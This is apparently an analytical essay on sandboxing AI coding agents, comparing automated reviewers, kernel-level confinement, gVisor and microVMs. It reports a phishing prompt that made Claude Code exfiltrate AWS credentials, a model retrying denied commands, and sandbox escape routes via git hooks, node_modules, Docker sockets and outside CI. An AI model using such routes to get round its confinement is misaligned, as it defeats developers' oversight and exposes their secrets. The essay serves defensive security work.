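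It is also hard to tell how much the reviewer contributed to a good result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against several models. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with every permission check off, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09%, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

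A denial works only if the agent complies with it. In an OpenAI test that began just after a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again. OpenAI recorded no such attempts by Astra.

### When the user delivers the attack

In February 2026, as part of an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt with a casual request to run it, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read the file containing the employee's AWS credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

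A classifier usually fails by overlooking planted text or misjudging what the user authorised. Here the employee did give the instruction, after being deceived by email before the agent started. A classifier that checked whether the action matched the user's request could correctly find that it did and still let the credentials out. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, and concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak.

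Auto mode now has hard denies, which cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The reviewer is supposed to block these actions even if the user asks for them. That should help with a phished prompt, provided the reviewer detects the theft; in earlier tests it missed 5.7% of synthetic data thefts, many of them disguised. But a hard deny ignores the user's wishes, so Anthropic has in effect accepted that for some actions a flat prohibition is better than trying to understand intent.

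### One layer among several

Neither company claims that these controls are sufficient. Anthropic writes that protection in the model "can't stand alone", and OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to good sandbox design and monitoring. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. That advice makes more sense if approval prompts are rare enough for people to read them.

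Codex shows how a sandbox and an automated reviewer can reduce the need for manual approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that ran within the sandbox without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent then found another way in four cases and asked the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

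The layers in this design aren't independent, though. Commands that Auto-review approves run outside the sandbox, so a mistaken approval removes the limit that might have contained the mistake. This makes the reviewer part of the sandbox's trusted computing base. A reviewer is safer if it can only refuse commands, or if the commands it approves are still subject to an outer limit that it can't lift.

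A sandbox can't settle the case where the agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job. The agent in the staging task must be able to delete from `events`, but a reviewer can intervene after the harness has parsed the tool call and before it starts `psql`. If the model has left out the date condition, the reviewer can compare the developer's request to clean up old records with a command that would empty the table. In auto mode, the reviewer can make the same comparison when the command is in `cleanup.sh`, provided the agent wrote that script during the session, because the reviewer also has the tool call that created the file. Auto mode might well refuse even the correct command, as it would with the old branches, until the developer names a cut-off date. If it refuses the faulty one, the command never reaches the database, and the harness returns the reason to the model, which can add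 the date or ask what "old" means.

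## The case for confining the agent's commands with the operating system

When the harness runs an agent's command, the command becomes an ordinary process, and the kernel already controls which files that process may open and which connections it may make. People who rely mainly on the operating system want to use this existing check to confine agents. The kernel checks each request against fixed rules and doesn't process the text that led to it, so an instruction planted in a README can't change what the kernel allows. Child processes inherit the limits. If the agent puts a deletion in `cleanup.sh`, and that script starts Python, which then starts `psql`, the same limits apply to all three.

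Ordinary file permissions are poorly suited to confining an agent because they mainly separate one user from another, and an agent normally runs as the developer. Web browsers had the same problem earlier. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025), a blog post from a programming project, gives the example of Firefox, which runs other companies' copy-protection plug-ins. Firefox can usually read everything in the user's home directory, but the plug-ins shouldn't be able to. The post quotes a 2009 definition of sandboxing as a program's ability to restrict a process's privileges in code, by choice and without an administrator's authority. A harness needs this ability to start `psql` with fewer rights than the developer has.

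### Linux and macOS

A Linux *namespace* gives a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the directory tree or the network. *Bubblewrap* is a small program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them. A simplified call for the staging project might look like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev \
      --bind /home/dev/app /home/dev/app \
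      --ro-bind /home/dev/app/.git /home/dev/app/.git \
      --unshare-net \
      bash cleanup.sh
```

The first option makes the whole disk visible but read-only, and the second supplies a minimal set of devices. The third makes the project folder writable, and the fourth makes the `.git` folder inside it read-only again. `--unshare-net` gives the script a new network with no route to any other machine, so a program inside can't get out by using an unusual protocol or ignoring its settings.

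Namespaces are a coarse control because they determine which resources a process can see. `--unshare-net` cuts off the host's network entirely, so it can't allow the staging server while blocking the production server. A namespace also can't control what a process writes to a file it is allowed to change.

*Seccomp* filters system calls. Each time the process makes a call, the kernel runs a short filter program that can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. The filter receives the call's number and its arguments as plain numbers. A number identifies the type of socket, so the filter can refuse internet sockets and still allow local ones. For a file name or a destination address, the argument is only a location in the process's memory, which the filter can't read. Seccomp therefore can't restrict writes to a particular folder.

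*Landlock* lets a process give the kernel a list of folders and the operations allowed in each. The kernel then refuses any other operations of those kinds by that process and its children. The process can add restrictions later but can't remove any. As first released, Landlock could only grant access, so a rule that allowed writing to the project folder also allowed writing to `.git`. Later versions can limit network connections by port number, but not by address.

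These tools work best in combination. In December 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex on Linux as using Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. *Codex CLI codex sandbox Subcommand* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Codex was using bubblewrap and adding Landlock on kernels from version 5.13 onwards. One reason for the change may be that a read-only mount can protect `.git` inside a writable project.

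On macOS the equivalent is *Seatbelt*. The harness writes a profile listing permitted and forbidden operations, with the paths they apply to, and starts the command under that profile. One profile can allow writes to the project, forbid writes to its `.git` folder and block the network. Developers start Seatbelt with the `sandbox-exec` command, which both Codex and Claude Code depend on. Willison (2025) called it "grossly under-documented", and outsiders have had to work out largely for themselves how to use it.

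### Building an equivalent on Windows

Windows had nothing that suited a coding agent. Until OpenAI built a sandbox for it, Codex users on Windows had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run with no restrictions at all. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why OpenAI rejected three existing tools:

- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need to access, but Codex may run any program on a developer's machine.
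- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the developer's own files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the project folder as low-trust, which would have let every other low-trust process on the machine write there too.

OpenAI's own design uses Windows file access lists. Windows gives each user and group a security identifier, and a file's access list sets what each identifier may do. OpenAI created an extra identifier that belongs to no real user, allowed it to write in the project, and denied it write access to the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders.

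Codex then starts each command with a *write-restricted token*. A token records whose authority a Windows process has. With this kind, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identifier on a short list in the token have permission. The list contains the invented identifier, the login session's identifier and the group Everyone, so a folder that Everyone may write to could stay writable from inside the sandbox.

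Blocking network access was harder. OpenAI didn't want to ask users for administrator rights, so its first version used environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. It pointed web traffic at a dead address and put fake SSH commands ahead of the real ones. This stopped many common tools, but a program could ignore the settings and open a socket itself. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and says it wasn't designed to withstand hostile code.

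Windows Firewall can enforce a network block, but its rules can't target a restricted token. They can target a user, but the sandboxed commands were running under the developer's own account. The current version therefore asks for administrator rights during setup and creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`. A helper program starts under one of the two accounts, creates the write-restricted token and launches the command. Vaughan notes that the earlier version is still available as a fallback.

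Windows accounts can't normally read each other's home folders, so the new accounts couldn't read the developer's files. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the developer could, so its setup program gives the new accounts access to the developer's home folder and several system directories. The default separation between accounts could have hidden secrets from the agent, but OpenAI gave that up so that ordinary development tools would keep working.

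### Claude Code's single exit

Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, announced in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), confines shell commands with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. By default, according to the company's *Sandboxing* documentation, a command can read almost the whole disk but can write only to the current project folder and its subfolders. It has no direct access to the internet.

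The only way out of the sandbox is a Unix socket, an endpoint that lets programs on the same machine exchange data, connected to an egress proxy outside. When `npm`, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, requests a download, the proxy checks the domain against an allowlist. If the domain isn't listed, the proxy prompts the user for permission.

Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables, the same method that was too weak in OpenAI's first Windows version. This method is much stronger on Linux when bubblewrap has removed all other network access. A program that ignores the variables and tries to connect directly will fail because it has no route to the outside. This is close to complete mediation for network traffic, as long as the sandbox is running and nobody has opened another socket through it.

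Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits only work together. Suppose an attacker has taken over the agent with a planted instruction. If the sandbox restricts writing but leaves the network open, the agent can read the developer's private SSH key and upload it. If the sandbox blocks the network but allows writing anywhere, the agent can add a line to `.bashrc`, a script that runs when the developer opens a terminal. The next time the developer opens one, the line runs outside the sandbox and uploads the key.

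Commands that stay within both limits can run without approval, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The company didn't publish the number of users or the tasks behind that figure, which measures the drop in interruptions rather than the number of attacks stopped. Fewer interruptions could still make people safer, because Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command after a long run of prompts.

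If the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude Code may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the usual approval process applies. Users can turn this option off. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click could cause a command to run unsandboxed this way, because the process that decides whether to apply the sandbox runs outside it.

The sandbox may also be missing. If bubblewrap isn't installed, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without protection, unless an administrator has configured it to stop. GitLab, which wraps its agents in Anthropic's open-source sandbox software, chose the same default and warns that an agent's job "can run fine and still be unprotected". It has since added a setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox is unavailable. Both defaults go against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access unless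 something explicitly permits it, though they let users run the tool when the sandbox is missing.

### Codex's default workspace

OpenAI explains its reasons for Codex's defaults in *Inside the Codex sandbox*. The built-in profile, `:workspace`, lets commands change files in the project and read most of the disk, but blocks network connections. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation says that Codex enforces its limits with Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux and its own sandbox on Windows, and that tools such as Git, package managers and test runners inherit those limits.

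Two folders inside a writable project stay read-only because other software trusts their contents. `.git` can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. If the agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit might run it outside the sandbox. `.codex` holds Codex's settings for the project, so an agent that could edit them might loosen the limits on its next session. Protecting `.codex` helps meet Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the checking mechanism. Protecting `.git` means the agent needs extra permission to make a commit, since commits normally write to that folder.

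OpenAI lets commands read broadly across the disk because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings stored outside the project, and many ordinary builds would fail without them. Blocking the network stops a command from uploading what it has read, but it also stops the agent from downloading a missing package. OpenAI expects users to grant network access when a task needs it.

These defaults are sensible for a developer's laptop, but they rely heavily on the network block. Once the user allows network access, everything the command can read may be at risk. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing just one broad domain, such as `github.com`, can let data leak.

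### Secrets on the disk and files that run later

Both companies acknowledge that sensitive files outside the project may remain readable, and OpenAI mentions configuration files containing API keys. Users can hide such files. One of Anthropic's sample configurations hides the home directory except the project, and Codex can block reads of particular files or of files whose names match a pattern.

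Hiding everything sensitive isn't always practical. In the staging task, `psql` reads the database's address and password from a settings file in the developer's home directory, so it can't log in if the sandbox hides that file. But if the file is readable and also holds the production password, any command in the sandbox can read the production password too. The kernel's rules apply to whole files, so the developer would have to put the two passwords in separate files.

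The agent's changes can also cause harm after its command has finished. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code-formatting tool that many projects install in the `node_modules` folder. The agent can write to that folder, and Git often ignores it, so a malicious change might not show up when the developer reviews the agent's work. Many editors run Prettier each time a file is saved, so the agent's code would then run outside the sandbox with all of the developer's permissions.

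OpenAI could also make `node_modules` read-only, but then the agent couldn't install packages. The same problem arises with any program a coding agent writes, because someone will eventually run it. A sandbox confines the process that writes a file, but not a process outside the sandbox that later uses the file. OpenAI says this is why it also relies on training the model to use its access as the user intended.

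Unix sockets can create a more immediate version of the problem. Docker, a program that runs other software in containers, accepts commands through a socket. Anthropic warns that if the user allows the sandbox to reach that socket, a command inside can effectively gain access to the whole machine through Docker. The command stays within the sandbox's rules, but Docker acts as a confused deputy, using its own authority to do what the sandbox forbids the command to do.

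### Confining the whole agent

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the harness's permission rules instead. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the developer's real desktop. Some newer products put the harness inside the boundary as well.

Hazmat, an open-source tool, runs Claude Code, Codex and similar agents under a separate user account. According to Help Net Security's *Hazmat* (2026), on macOS it backs up the project, builds a sandbox policy for the session, switches to the agent's account and starts the harness, with a firewall rule already in place. The account has its own home directory and shares only the chosen project, so the developer's keys are out of reach from the start. OpenAI's Windows design also uses separate accounts, but gives them permission to read the developer's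 home folder. Hazmat's approach hides secrets better but probably means more setup for tools that expect to find their settings in that folder.

Before the session starts, a Hazmat command lists what the agent may write, what it may read and whether it may use the network. The user approves one set of limits instead of a long series of commands. Users may not read the list carefully, but they only have to read it once per session.

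Nono, a tool from nolabs, confines the agent with Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that the limits last as long as the process does. A harness under such limits can't lift them to run a blocked command, however convincing the request. Nono can also give each tool call its own, narrower set of permissions, and it keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox. On Windows it needs WSL2, which runs a real Linux kernel.

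If the harness runs inside the sandbox and the model runs in a provider's data centre, the sandbox can't cut off the network completely, because the harness has to reach the provider. The sandbox has to leave an exit, and something has to check what goes through it. AWS's Strands Box, released as a developer preview in October 2026, uses Seatbelt to close every exit except those with policy checks. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) quotes AWS's Marc Brooker, who concedes that the extra checks mean "more code it needs to trust", and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

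### Sharing a kernel with the agent

Namespaces, seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt and Windows tokens all leave the agent's commands on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. In LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*, Alex Zenla, chief technology officer of Edera, argues that a single serious bug in the Linux kernel can undermine several of these protections at once, and that agents are very good at finding bugs. Edera sells isolation that doesn't rely on a shared kernel, so she has a commercial interest in the argument, but she is right that these protections depend on the kernel. The whole kernel is part of the trusted computing base, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many for anyone to test completely.

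Setting up a sandbox can expose slightly more of that code. Bubblewrap usually relies on *user namespaces*, which let an ordinary program reach parts of the kernel that used to be reserved for administrators. Ubuntu has restricted them by default since version 24.04. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap from the restriction, which is clearly better than lifting it for every program on the machine, as a command in OpenAI's documentation does.

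In reply to the wider objection, Anthropic argues that standard mechanisms such as seccomp had withstood well-funded attackers for years before anyone built AI agents. These mechanisms have been dependable in its own products, where the part that failed was a proxy the company had written itself. This record is a good reason to prefer an old, widely used mechanism to a new one, but it is weaker evidence that the kernel will withstand agents that can search for bugs quickly and cheaply.

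The same reasoning counts against the more elaborate operating-system sandboxes. On Windows, Codex depends on a setup program, a helper that launches commands, two special accounts and firewall rules, all of which OpenAI had to design or configure. OpenAI has published the code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads*, so outsiders can at least inspect it.

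OpenAI points out that many developers have customized their laptops over time to suit their work. Reproducing that environment in a container takes effort, and some tools still have to run on the machine itself. Developers are more likely to turn on a sandbox that works in their existing environment, and even an imperfect sandbox is much better than giving the agent full access. I expect this practical argument to be strongest for a single developer's laptop.

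 It carries less on a server where thousands of customers' agents share one kernel, which is the case Zenla has in mind.

### Stopping the staging deletion at the connection

In the staging task, the kernel can block the connection when `psql` tries to reach the database. Under the default settings of Codex or Claude Code, the direct connection fails, `psql` prints an error and the rows remain in the database. But the developer did ask the agent to delete old records, so she now has to make an exception for the connection.

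Claude Code's proxy suits programs that can use a proxy, and `psql` can't do so by itself. Claude would probably ask to run the command outside the sandbox. Agreeing would be the easiest exception for the developer to make, but also the worst, because the command would then run with all of her access.

A firewall rule could be much narrower. Firewalls can match traffic by user account, so if the agent's commands run under a separate account, as they do with Hazmat and with Codex on Windows, an administrator could let that account reach only the staging server's address. Suppose a colleague has edited the settings file so that "staging" now leads to production. `psql` reads the production address from the file and tries to connect, but the firewall blocks the connection before `psql` sends the password. If the address is correct but the model has left out the date condition, the firewall allows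 the connection and the database deletes every row in `events`.

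## The case for a separate kernel or machine

With Seatbelt, Landlock and similar tools, one kernel bug can remove an agent's limits and expose everything else on the machine. People who find this risk too high want agent-written code to run on its own kernel, so that an attacker who breaks that kernel controls only a machine with little of value on it.

Filtering system calls doesn't remove the risk, because some bugs are in calls that ordinary programs need. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux bug. A program could use it to take control of system memory by opening a particular system file and running several threads with the right timing. A tighter filter also breaks more software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 different system calls, while a trivial Linux program needs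 only 15. An agent may install and run almost anything, so its filter has to allow something close to the larger number.

The danger grows when many customers' agents share a server. Zenla, the Edera founder, told LinuxInsider that with thousands of sessions running at once, "every co-tenant becomes another attacker against the same kernel". AWS took a similar view before coding agents existed. When it first built Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on shared servers, it used containers to separate each customer's own programs but put different customers in different virtual machines.

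### How four kinds of sandbox handle one system call

Suppose `psql` has opened its settings file and now makes a `read` system call to get the contents.

A *container* is a group of processes that the host machine's kernel isolates with namespaces, resource limits and usually a seccomp filter. When a program in the container makes a system call, the host kernel runs it directly with whatever arguments the program supplied.

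gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between, but this one is an ordinary program. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls, file systems and networking in the programming language Go. gVisor intercepts the `read`, and the Sentry handles it. If the file is on the host, the Sentry may make a `read` call of its own, but it never passes on the program's call or arguments. Other calls never reach the host at all. When a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry takes the answer from its own table, as gVisor's introduction for security researchers explains.

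In a microVM, the call goes to the guest kernel, a real Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. If the guest kernel doesn't already have the contents in memory, it requests a block from its virtual disk, and the *virtual machine monitor*, a host program that simulates the machine's devices, reads that block from a file on the host. Firecracker, the monitor AWS built for Lambda, simulates little more than a disk, a network card and a serial console. A full virtual machine handles the call the same way, but its monitor simulates a general-purpose computer, including old hardware that few programs still need.

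| Sandbox | What receives the `read` | What an attacker must break to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | The host kernel, through any call the filter permits |
| gVisor | Sentry | The Sentry, then the host kernel through the few calls the Sentry may make |
| Firecracker microVM | Guest kernel | Usually the guest kernel, then Firecracker or KVM (the part of Linux that runs virtual machines), then the restrictions around Firecracker |
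| Full virtual machine with QEMU | Guest kernel | Usually the guest kernel, then QEMU's simulated devices or KVM |

A full virtual machine isn't necessarily safer than a microVM, because each simulated device adds code that an attacker can probe. Agache and colleagues count more than 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU, a widely used monitor, and about 50,000 in Firecracker. According to QEMU's documentation, a guest that exploits a bug in a simulated device can then act on the host with the QEMU process's privileges. Both monitors also depend on KVM, which adds 120,000 lines. Firecracker and KVM together are still far smaller than the whole Linux kernel, but perhaps too large to analyse as completely as Anderson wanted.

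The monitor still uses the host kernel, but Agache and colleagues argue that it mostly uses code that other programs also run frequently. They cite a study that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code.

gVisor's developers don't claim to be safer than a virtual machine. They argue that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code, and they warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system secure by itself. gVisor doesn't stop Spectre-style attacks, in which a program infers another program's data from the processor's behaviour. Its developers say that virtual machines have the same problem and that the host's kernel or hardware has to deal with it.

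Shared folders can weaken a microVM considerably. The documentation for libkrun, a library for building microVMs, warns users to treat the guest and the monitor as a single entity. If the user shares a host folder with the guest, libkrun doesn't stop the guest from reaching other folders on the same file system, or even other file systems. The user has to confine the monitor with the host's tools, such as namespaces. Coding agents nearly always need a shared folder, so with libkrun the protection of the developer's files still depends partly on the host kernel's access rules.

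### Anthropic's container and virtual machine

Anthropic uses a separate kernel in two products, for different reasons. When Claude writes code in claude.ai, the company's chat product, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own files, which disappear afterwards. None of the code runs on the user's computer, so the container is there to protect Anthropic's servers and keep customers isolated from one another. Before launch, the security team concentrated on the newer parts around gVisor, such as the network configuration and internal logins. This design limits the damage Claude can do, but Claude can't access the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

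Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer, so it needs access to some of the user's files. Anthropic decided against relying on approval prompts because it doesn't expect an office worker to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes files ending in `.tmp`. Cowork instead runs code in a full virtual machine, using Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's HCS on Windows. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. The only host files it can access are those in the folder the user has chosen and in a `.claude` folder.

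Cowork can share a folder in three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. An accountant might share last year's invoices read-only and allow changes, but no deletions, in a folder of reports. Claude could probably still ruin a report there by overwriting it. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, could lead from the shared folder to private files elsewhere, so Cowork has to find the link's real destination before it checks whether access is allowed.

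The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. The virtual machine receives a single-session token with narrower rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. Of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms, two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if Claude gained full control of the guest. Anthropic kept the other four simple because it relies mainly on the outer two.

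Claude can still damage anything in the shared folder, and one reported attack sent files out of the machine through an allowlisted domain. Connectors also give Claude access to other services.

### Where the agent loop should run

Cowork's first version ran the whole agent, including the harness, inside a virtual machine. Claude was an ordinary Linux user there, and no program outside the virtual machine could grant it an exception. Claude Code's harness, by contrast, can run a command outside its sandbox.

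Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Before that, the whole product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Now Claude can still reply to the user and help find the fault. Anthropic says the move reduced security only slightly because the machine still limits the files and network that Claude's code can reach. That is a fair defence for code in the guest, but the harness now runs on the user's computer, so a flaw in it is more serious.

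Local MCP servers, the programs that connect Cowork to tools on the same computer, also moved to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and its updates tended to break them. Some couldn't run there because they needed to work with other programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now leaves administrators to decide which of these servers to allow, as with any other software a user might install.

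The company had similar trouble with its hosted agents, which use containers on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company first put the harness, the session's log and Claude's code in one container. This was simple to build, and the agent could edit files directly. But when a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers often couldn't investigate a stuck session either, because that meant opening a shell in a container that held user data.

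Anthropic originally kept the harness, the log and credentials in the same container. To steal the credentials, an attacker only needed an injected instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the harness and the log out of the container. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, and if the container fails, Claude receives an error and can request a new one. OpenAI made the same separation in its developer toolkit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution*. The toolkit keeps credentials away from generated code and can continue a run from its last checkpoint in a new container.

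*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) applies the idea to a developer's own computer. Working with Prime Radiant, an AI research lab, Willison released three prototypes in November. A coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) runs on the Mac as usual but sends its commands to a Linux machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. One prototype uses Apple's containers and another uses QEMU. The third runs Linux in a simulated PC written in WebAssembly, a format for running code in a confined environment, so it needs only Node.js, which runs JavaScript. None of them has network access by default.

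Willison also considered running the agent inside the sandbox, as Fly.io's Sprites does. He kept it outside so that the agent couldn't modify itself or its immediate environment, and because this makes the boundary clearer and easier to audit. He particularly wants to protect people who use cheap or local models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

This arrangement works only if the harness has no other way to run commands. Willison's instructions for Pi include an option that turns off its built-in tools. Without that option, the harness could presumably still run commands directly on the Mac, outside the Linux machine.

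The argument about credentials doesn't settle where the loop should go. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for macOS that runs all of Claude Code inside the guest, while a small proxy on the host adds the login details to its requests. A loop inside the guest can still be allowed exceptions. Claude can ask for a file from outside the shared folder, and the user approves or refuses the request on the Mac. The loop's location matters less than whether any component can run a command outside the machine or widen the machine's access, and who can make that component do so. For a hosted service, where a lost session may mean hours of lost work, the case for putting the loop outside is very strong.

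### What a separate machine costs

Virtual machines used to take seconds to start, which was too slow for this kind of work. Firecracker starts running application code in less than 125 milliseconds, and one server can create up to 150 microVMs per second. *Firecracker* (2020) reports about 3 MB of extra memory per microVM, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, though Firecracker's disk access was slow. A libkrun microVM starts in hundreds of milliseconds on a Fedora desktop, according to Fedora Magazine.

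Whether a 125-millisecond start-up time matters depends on the job. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool built on ordinary Linux restrictions, argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. If each such script had its own Firecracker machine, starting the machine would take about 70% of the total time. But an agent also has to wait for its model, and *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, gives 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for one response. One start-up would add between 4% and 25% to that wait. If the machine lasts for a whole session, the delay occurs only once and is negligible.

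Preparing the machine can take longer than booting it. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times in existing sandboxes to the libraries and datasets that agents' code needs, and reduces the delay by starting from saved snapshots. It also warns that some snapshot systems let separate requests share data in memory, which can weaken the isolation between them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes how operators can keep a pool of sandboxes ready on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers.

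Another remedy is to start a machine only when the agent needs one. When Anthropic ran its hosted harness inside the container, every session had to wait for the container to start, even if it never ran any code. After Anthropic moved the harness out, the median wait for the first piece of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

gVisor is slower in other ways. *Caging the Agents* reports that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20% to 40% slower. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for a model, so the delay hardly mattered. It would probably matter more to a coding agent that compiles a large project. Some build tools may also fail, because a program can't use a Linux feature that gVisor's developers haven't reimplemented.

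For developers, the bigger drawback is often losing the tools and settings on their own machine. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents, of whom 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with network connections or ports, eight complained about having to set everything up again, and seven found sharing files difficult or slow. He recruited people through his own contacts and his university and treats the survey as an informal signal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among developers in general.

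He then ran 23 tests of everyday features on five microVM sandboxes for the Mac. Docker Sandboxes and his own SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis chose the tests himself, which probably favours his product, but all five shared one failure. When a developer edits a shared file on the Mac, programs inside the sandbox aren't notified, so a web server that normally reloads edited files might not do so.

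Making a sandbox more convenient can also weaken its isolation. SideKernel automatically makes any port opened in the guest available on the Mac, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service there.

Agents that need a graphics processor are also harder to isolate. Zenla, whose company sells a product for isolating these chips, estimates that such isolation is ten years behind isolation for ordinary processors. She plausibly attributes the gap to the drivers, which are large, often closed-source, and run with full kernel privileges.

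### Security software that can't see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which checks each employee's computer for suspicious files and processes. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. Claude runs inside a virtual machine, which appears to the host as a single process. The isolation that contains Claude also prevents the company's software from inspecting the files and programs inside the virtual machine.

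Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but concedes that reading them afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. Running the agent loop outside the sandbox can help, because the record of the agent's requests then survives outside it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that the log of its hosted agents holds every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a run. But if Claude runs `cleanup.sh`, such a log may show only the command and its output, while monitoring software inside the machine could record every program the script started.

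gVisor also hides its processes from the host's usual tools, but it has a monitoring feature that can detect intrusions inside the sandbox. A company that must watch every process therefore has a reason to prefer gVisor, or to install its security software in the guest as well, if the product allows that.

### Matching the sandbox to the user and the task

Anthropic's rule is that isolation should be stronger when the user is less able to judge what the agent is doing. It gives developers Claude Code's lighter sandbox because they can usually read a shell command, and gives office workers a virtual machine. The rule makes sense for the user's own mistakes but is less convincing for attacks, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's trial let a dangerous command through.

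Companies that run code for many customers have the strongest reason to use microVMs. AWS designed Firecracker to run thousands of small, short-lived programs on one server. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses it to give every agent job its own machine, because it provides the strongest isolation of the options that start quickly enough. gVisor suits operators who want to share memory flexibly between sandboxes, or whose servers are themselves virtual machines and can't start others inside. For agents that run generated code, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends gVisor or Kata Containers, which puts containers in small virtual machines. It also advises a fresh sandbox for each session, so that one user's data or planted instructions can't affect the next user.

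The choice is closer on a developer's laptop. Fedora Magazine recommends microVMs for running coding agents unattended, but advises a full virtual machine, preferably in the cloud, for software that might be dangerous. Software that escapes a virtual machine in the cloud doesn't land on the developer's computer. Even Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox, says it isn't obvious how much safer one is than Seatbelt, because that depends on which attacks the user is worried about. For very short scripts, *Sandlock* makes a reasonable case for keeping the shared kernel.

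A separate machine also doesn't limit what the agent can start elsewhere. Willison (2026) asked Claude, working in Anthropic's web version of Claude Code, to test a microVM tool. Claude found that it was already running in a Firecracker microVM and couldn't start another one inside it, so it used its access to the code repository to run the tests on GitHub's servers. Willison was pleased with the solution, but an agent with worse instructions could use the same access to run code outside its own machine.

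### The settings file in the staging task

The staging deletion fails earlier in a virtual machine like Cowork's than under the default sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code. Those sandboxes let `psql` read the settings file in the developer's home directory, then block its connection. In the virtual machine, the guest kernel handles the request to open the file, but the guest has a different home directory that doesn't contain it. The command therefore fails before `psql` gets the database's address or password.

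The developer can allow the job by creating a settings file in the guest with only the staging entry and permitting a connection to the staging server. The production password then stays on the host. If a colleague edits "staging" in her own settings file to point to production, the guest's copy still has the right address. A command with no date condition would still reach the staging database. If the developer connects the database through a local MCP server, Cowork runs that server on the host with the real password, and the deletion never passes through the virtual machine.

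## The case for checking every action at a gateway or proxy

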